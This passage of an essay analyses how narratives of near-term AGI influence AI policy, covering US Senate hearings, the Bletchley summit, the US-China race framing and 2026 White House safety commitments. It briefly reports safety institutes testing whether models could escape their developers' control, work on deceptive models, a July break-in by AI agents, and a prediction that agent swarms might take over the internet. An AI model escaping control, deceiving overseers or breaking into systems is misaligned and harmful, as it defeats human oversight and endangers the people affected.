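Voters may also oppose data centres for reasons that campaigners don't give, though. In its June poll, the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules for AI, and 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and transparency rules, support for the ban fell to 38%. Rules for AI systems do not save water or lower electricity bills, so if people had cared only about those things, the change should have made little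 difference. The rules also included retraining for workers, so some of the 19-point fall may reflect worries about work.

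## What talk of near-term AGI does to policy

Presidents and prime ministers find it harder than voters do to avoid taking a view about AGI, because the people building AI keep telling them that superintelligence may be a few years away. Voters can reject a data centre without having such a view.

Officials often repeat what developers tell them, but they may have wanted the policy anyway and borrowed the words afterwards. Four signs together would be good evidence that a narrative changed a policy: officials repeat it, the decision comes soon after it spreads, the measure follows its logic, and no event or ordinary interest explains the measure better. For example, if a council builds a flood wall after a consultant's warning, but the river had flooded the high street a month earlier, the flood may explain the decision better than the warning does.

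### The Senate's hearings on AI

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI". Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of recordings, sorting the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouping passages that expressed a view of AI into themes. Three ideas kept coming up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because their AI carries American values. Leach calls the third idea AI nationalism.

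Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

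Leach presents these ideas as passing from industry to the senators, but in some of the quotations the senator spoke first. William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Cory Booker had already used the same image at the first. Senator Chris Coons raised the spread of Chinese values at the first hearing, while the executive Leach quotes warning against China's approach to regulation spoke at the fifth. The senators did not get these ideas from that later testimony, though they may have picked them up from earlier lobbying or the news.

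The paper's counts are also inconsistent. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but elsewhere that 21 people testified, which would make ten just under half. The appendix classifies Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly industry, although Marcus is one of the industry's best-known critics and Bengio had signed the open letter asking for a pause.

The hearings did not lead to a broad federal law on AI. Belief in inevitability could explain this, but so could a divided Congress that passes few ambitious laws on anything. Blumenthal's conduct suggests that the belief was not decisive. He evidently thought that Congress could regulate AI even though nobody could pause it, since in September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models.

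Leach is persuasive about how senators talked but much less so about what they did. Repeating an industry's claim also doesn't make it a misunderstanding. Leach assumes that AI models only copy existing work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has made that hard to defend, although nobody has yet used AI to cure cancer.

### Bletchley and the institutes

The British case fits the four signs better. In late May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Within a week, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed the statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In early June Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety, which he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In a speech the week before the summit, he said that humanity might, in the most extreme and unlikely case, lose control of a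 superintelligence, but that people did not need to lose sleep over it.

At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, jointly declared that the most advanced AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain turned a taskforce it had set up earlier that year into an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, and the United States announced an institute of its own. Japan, Singapore and others followed.

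Britain's choice of what to test reflected the warnings. It hired specialists to find out whether the newest models could help somebody make a weapon or escape their developers' control, whereas a government worried mainly about biased hiring software would have sent inspectors to employers. No disaster had yet shown that such a body was necessary. The success of ChatGPT explains why Sunak wanted a summit about AI, but not why he wanted one about future catastrophes. He also had ordinary political reasons for a summit, since he hoped to make Britain a centre of the AI industry and it put him at the head of an international effort, but these don't explain the focus on catastrophes either.

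Not all the guests believed in superintelligence. A group photograph from the second day, reproduced in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), includes Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but also Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which regards AGI as an excuse for ignoring present problems. Being invited did not necessarily give critics influence, and the declaration's most quoted phrase was about catastrophe.

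The British institute has since broadened its work. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) finds that its agenda covers misuse, bias and the resilience of society as well as loss of control and deceptive models. In 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name, and the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of its American counterpart. Both bodies survived, though their powers were modest from the start. The British institute, for example, can test a model but cannot block its release.

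President Biden went slightly further two days before the summit opened. He signed an executive order requiring developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach that total. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that the threshold equates computing power with danger and neglects how people use a model. The threshold is crude, as they say, but officials used it to decide who must file a report, and it can be good enough for that. A tax office may likewise look more closely at large incomes without supposing that only the rich cheat. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

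### A race with China

American politicians of both parties describe AI as a race with China. On 29 September 2026 Trump said that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) adds that Johnson had also called fear of AI a Chinese psychological operation.

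Officials also repeat the race narrative, and their measures follow its logic. In January 2025, Trump issued an executive order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, urging the country to "act decisively to retain global leadership". That July, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

The timing of American chip controls fits less well with the idea that talk of AGI drives policy. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and gave military reasons. Rivalry with China would probably have shaped American AI policy even if nobody had mentioned AGI. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that Russia treats AI as a strategic asset because it wants to avoid depending on Western platforms, while China ties AI to its plans for economic modernisation and social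 stability. Governments can pursue these aims without expecting superintelligence.

Talk of near-term AGI adds the idea that coming second is worthless. Countries that come second in most technologies still benefit, and some later take the lead, as Germany and the United States did after industrialising later than Britain. "No second place" makes sense if the first country to build superintelligence gains a permanent advantage, for instance because its AI improves itself faster than rivals can catch up. Politicians who use the phrase seldom defend that assumption, though most of the argument depends on it.

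Trump says that America is "leading by a lot", and gives this as a reason not to cooperate much with China: "Why would I want to do anything?" But a large lead usually makes it easier to slow down. If American developers were eight months ahead, a two-month pause would still leave them six months ahead. The argument against pausing would be stronger if the lead were small or if nobody could measure it. Supporters of the race could reasonably add that China might not copy an American pause, but they would then have to argue about verification rather than who is winning.

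Dean Ball, the main staff author of the Action Plan, rejects the comparison altogether. Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, asked him about it in the week that OpenAI, his present employer, released GPT-6 Astra. Ball said that if he could change one thing about the plan, it would be the title. Speaking as a private citizen, he said that "an arms race here benefits nobody", though he left policy towards China to elected leaders. His remarks are a reason for caution about the first of the four signs, because a slogan on the cover of an official document doesn't prove that its drafter believed it.

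The AI Futures Project wants the two countries to agree to stop racing. In July 2026 the group proposed a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, and asked AI companies to disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Axios' *First look* notes that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In that story, fear of China gives an American company a reason to rush ahead despite its own safety problems. Readers could conclude either that America must move faster or that the race must be stopped, so knowing that a powerful person has read the scenario reveals little about which policy it will lead to.

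In practice, the United States and China have not fully acted as if the loser of an AI race would disappear. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which they would need only if both countries were still around to use it.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

The most direct attempt to change policy with talk of superintelligence came in the autumn of 2026, much of it from inside the AI companies. In August, employees of leading developers, including Ball, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* to ask governments to work out how they could slow AI development if they ever needed to. Ball told Berruezo that governments should be able to do this, but feared that badly designed powers could become a "hugely tyrannical power grab". On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders called for an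 immediate pause, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put human extinction on the front pages that month.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He wanted leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted government regulation, coordination among companies helped by democratic governments, and eventually some agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI had already published a text by Chris Lehane that favoured mandatory national safety requirements and promised support for international ways of deciding when development should "slow or stop". Altman backed Amodei, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he expected progress to remain rapid.

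Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. He said each laboratory already had "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace, so there was no need for a collective slowdown. Jensen Huang thought the risks were overblown. The industry was therefore divided, and the president could choose which executives to believe.

Trump's position on AI wavered. In July, Axios reported that his administration had just come round to the idea of AI safety. On 13 September he rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he phoned Huang during a podcast recording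 the same day, and that they agreed there was too much alarm. The following week he told the United Nations that America rejected global regulation of AI.

On 29 September Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Brockman, Sundar Pichai, Elon Musk and others. Kinnard (2026) reports in *'We can't stifle it'* that he promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of AI. He also signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with six companies (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to adopt robust internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and nobody can take a company to court for breaking it.

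| Amodei's proposal | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Evaluators with employee-like access to each leading company | Companies agreed to independent external audits |
| Regulation by government | Voluntary steps that it "may make sense to codify" later |
| Companies coordinate to slow development | No slowdown among the reported terms |
| Cooperation with democracies, then with authoritarian governments | A separate channel with China for AI incidents, and a rejection of global regulation |

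The outside audits resemble Amodei's evaluators, but the agreement is closer to Zuckerberg's view on the main question of pace, because it lets each company set its own speed. NPR also notes that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. If the White House had based the policy on claims of imminent danger, it would at least have begun working out how to slow development, as staff asked in their letter.

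Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), its purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not explain what powers it would have. He used the developers' term but did not mention the danger that many of them associate with it.

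In early November, Trump was open to guardrails again, provided that they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He had said roughly the same on 13 September, so the "hoax" posts look more like an interruption of this position than its starting point. Ten days after the November remarks, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that America opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). His opposition to binding rules hardly changed that autumn, although his tone shifted several times.

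Even this limited movement has more than one possible cause. Besides the narrative of near-term AGI, the most obvious is the July break-in by AI agents, which alarmed people who had no interest in superintelligence and which Amodei cited as a reason to slow down. But officials could have responded to hacking with better computer security and stricter liability. The proposal to slow down all frontier development depends on a further belief, that the next systems will be far more dangerous. Amodei made that case by predicting that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet, and the break-in gave people a reason to listen.

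Pressure from voters is another possible cause besides talk of AGI. The White House lunch took place five weeks before the midterm elections, and the companies agreed to give more money to local schools or reduce energy costs in towns that objected to data centres. Trump predicted that data centres were "going to be very popular". The offer to towns was the part of the deal that addressed complaints about electricity bills, and it would have made sense even if nobody at the lunch had expected AGI.

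### Who gains from the rules

Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Critics of the AI companies have an answer, which is that the companies expect the regulation to suit them. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Applied to AI, the argument has four steps:

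1. Developers warn of a future danger that hardly anyone else can assess.
2. Lawmakers turn to the developers for advice.
3. The resulting rules, such as licences and audits, cost about the same for a small company as for a large one.
4. The largest developers keep out competitors, and lawmakers neglect rules on privacy, copyright or working conditions that would cost the developers more.

The third step can matter a lot. Suppose that complying with a licensing system costs $20 million a year. That is about 0.025% of revenue for a company that brings in $81 billion a year, as Anthropic did before its IPO, but 40% for a start-up that brings in $50 million. At the first Senate hearing, Altman himself proposed an agency that would license the most capable models.

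The same hearing contains evidence for a different kind of capture. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Such rules would put much of the burden on the hospital or bank that uses a model, and less on the company that built it. A firm can want that without exaggerating future danger. Altman told the senators that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source projects, the opposite of what someone trying to shut them out would ask for. Leach regards this as rhetoric that hides how much the largest companies dominate the field. That may be so, but then the theory needs evidence beyond what executives say.

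Companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Almost no start-up could have afforded such a model, so the bill was close to what large firms would want if the capture argument were right. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic criticised an early draft but concluded after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Meta's opposition to a coordinated slowdown in 2026 also fits the theory poorly, since Meta is among the companies best able to pay for compliance.

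Scientists outside the companies also want stricter rules than the companies do. Hinton and Bengio supported the California bill. Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both testified to the Senate, had signed the letter asking for a pause. After the White House lunch, Robin Jia of the University of Southern California questioned putting so much faith in self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard called for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers. These positions are hard to explain if talk of danger is a sales device for incumbents, because the people who hold them have no such business and the rules they want would hurt incumbents most.

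But the reply does not rule out self-interest on the companies' part. The economist Bruce Yandle described how American Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans increased their own sales. Sincere scientists and calculating executives could support an AI law for equally different reasons. A company can also praise regulation in general while fighting each particular bill, which requires little of it and makes it look responsible. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 and opposed the California bill a year later. It argued that the federal government should set such safety rules, though Congress showed no sign of passing any.

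It therefore helps to ask who would bear the burden of a proposal. Amodei's plan for companies to admit evaluators would mostly inconvenience those companies, so it does not look much like an attempt at regulatory capture. His call for companies to coordinate their pace deserves more suspicion, because competitors who agree to slow down together may also protect one another's profits. That is a good reason for a government to supervise such an agreement and for competition authorities to know its terms. The September accord is open to the simplest charge of capture, that six powerful companies helped shape their own obligations, which nobody can enforce.

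### How inevitability narrows the choices

Blumenthal's remark about a pause illustrates a subtler effect on policy. A politician who believes that AI will arrive whatever anyone does will not spend time working out how to stop it. Oldenburg and Papyshev examined this effect in three manifestos. *The Problem* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, and warns of extinction. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* celebrates growth through technology and free markets. The third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies how AI harms marginalised communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what role science plays, and how much of that future people can still change.

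They found that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt their own remedy. MIRI presents a choice between a global off switch and extinction; Andreessen, between free markets and stagnation; and DAIR, between a transfer of power to communities and ever deeper inequality. To a reader who accepts any of these accounts, the many measures in between, such as insurance, inspections, trial periods and compensation for victims, look like distractions.

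This criticism is fairest to Andreessen, who treats almost any regulation as an obstacle to a good outcome that markets would otherwise deliver. It is less fair to MIRI, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and to DAIR, which thinks that people can refuse to build a harmful system. Both warn of harm that they think people can prevent, so they deny that AI's course is inevitable in the sense that Blumenthal and Dally assumed. MIRI may be wrong that only one remedy would work, but it still thinks that people can change the outcome. Choosing a single manifesto for each camp also makes the camps look more rigid than they are, since few people who worry about extinction are as pessimistic as MIRI.

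Belief in inevitability can also lead to different policies. The AI Futures Project thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether, so it wants to spend more than a decade preparing for it. Ball told Berruezo that AI systems acting independently in the economy are probably inevitable, but that the law should forbid them to own property. Declaring a decision inevitable is most harmful when a few companies or a legislature could still reverse it, because then nobody asks them to justify it.

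Oldenburg and Papyshev find signs that many governments' policies treat the future of AI as already settled. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes in advance, as if officials could foresee how people will use them. Brazil treats AI as a precondition for progress. They also cite Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who compared national AI strategies and found that China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable. Those strategies came out before ChatGPT, so the sense that a country must adopt AI or fall behind is older than the claim that AGI is a few years away. Governments may have learned to think this way from earlier technologies.

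Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other channel, and they suggest interviewing the people involved. Until someone does so, a resemblance between a manifesto and a law could have other explanations. European legislators, for instance, sorted medical devices by risk long before anyone asked them to regulate AI.

Oldenburg and Papyshev propose that governments instead base policy on what AI systems observably do. Officials would record incidents, try out rules on a small scale, revise them often, and give injured people a clear way to complain and get compensation. This would improve policy on biased software or dangerous medical advice, where there are victims and mistakes can be corrected. It would help much less with a system that might escape control permanently, because officials could not try again. Oldenburg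 and Papyshev acknowledge this problem, and point out that nuclear regulators learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island and also used probability models to plan for accidents that had not happened. They leave open whether AI will give anyone the same chance to learn.
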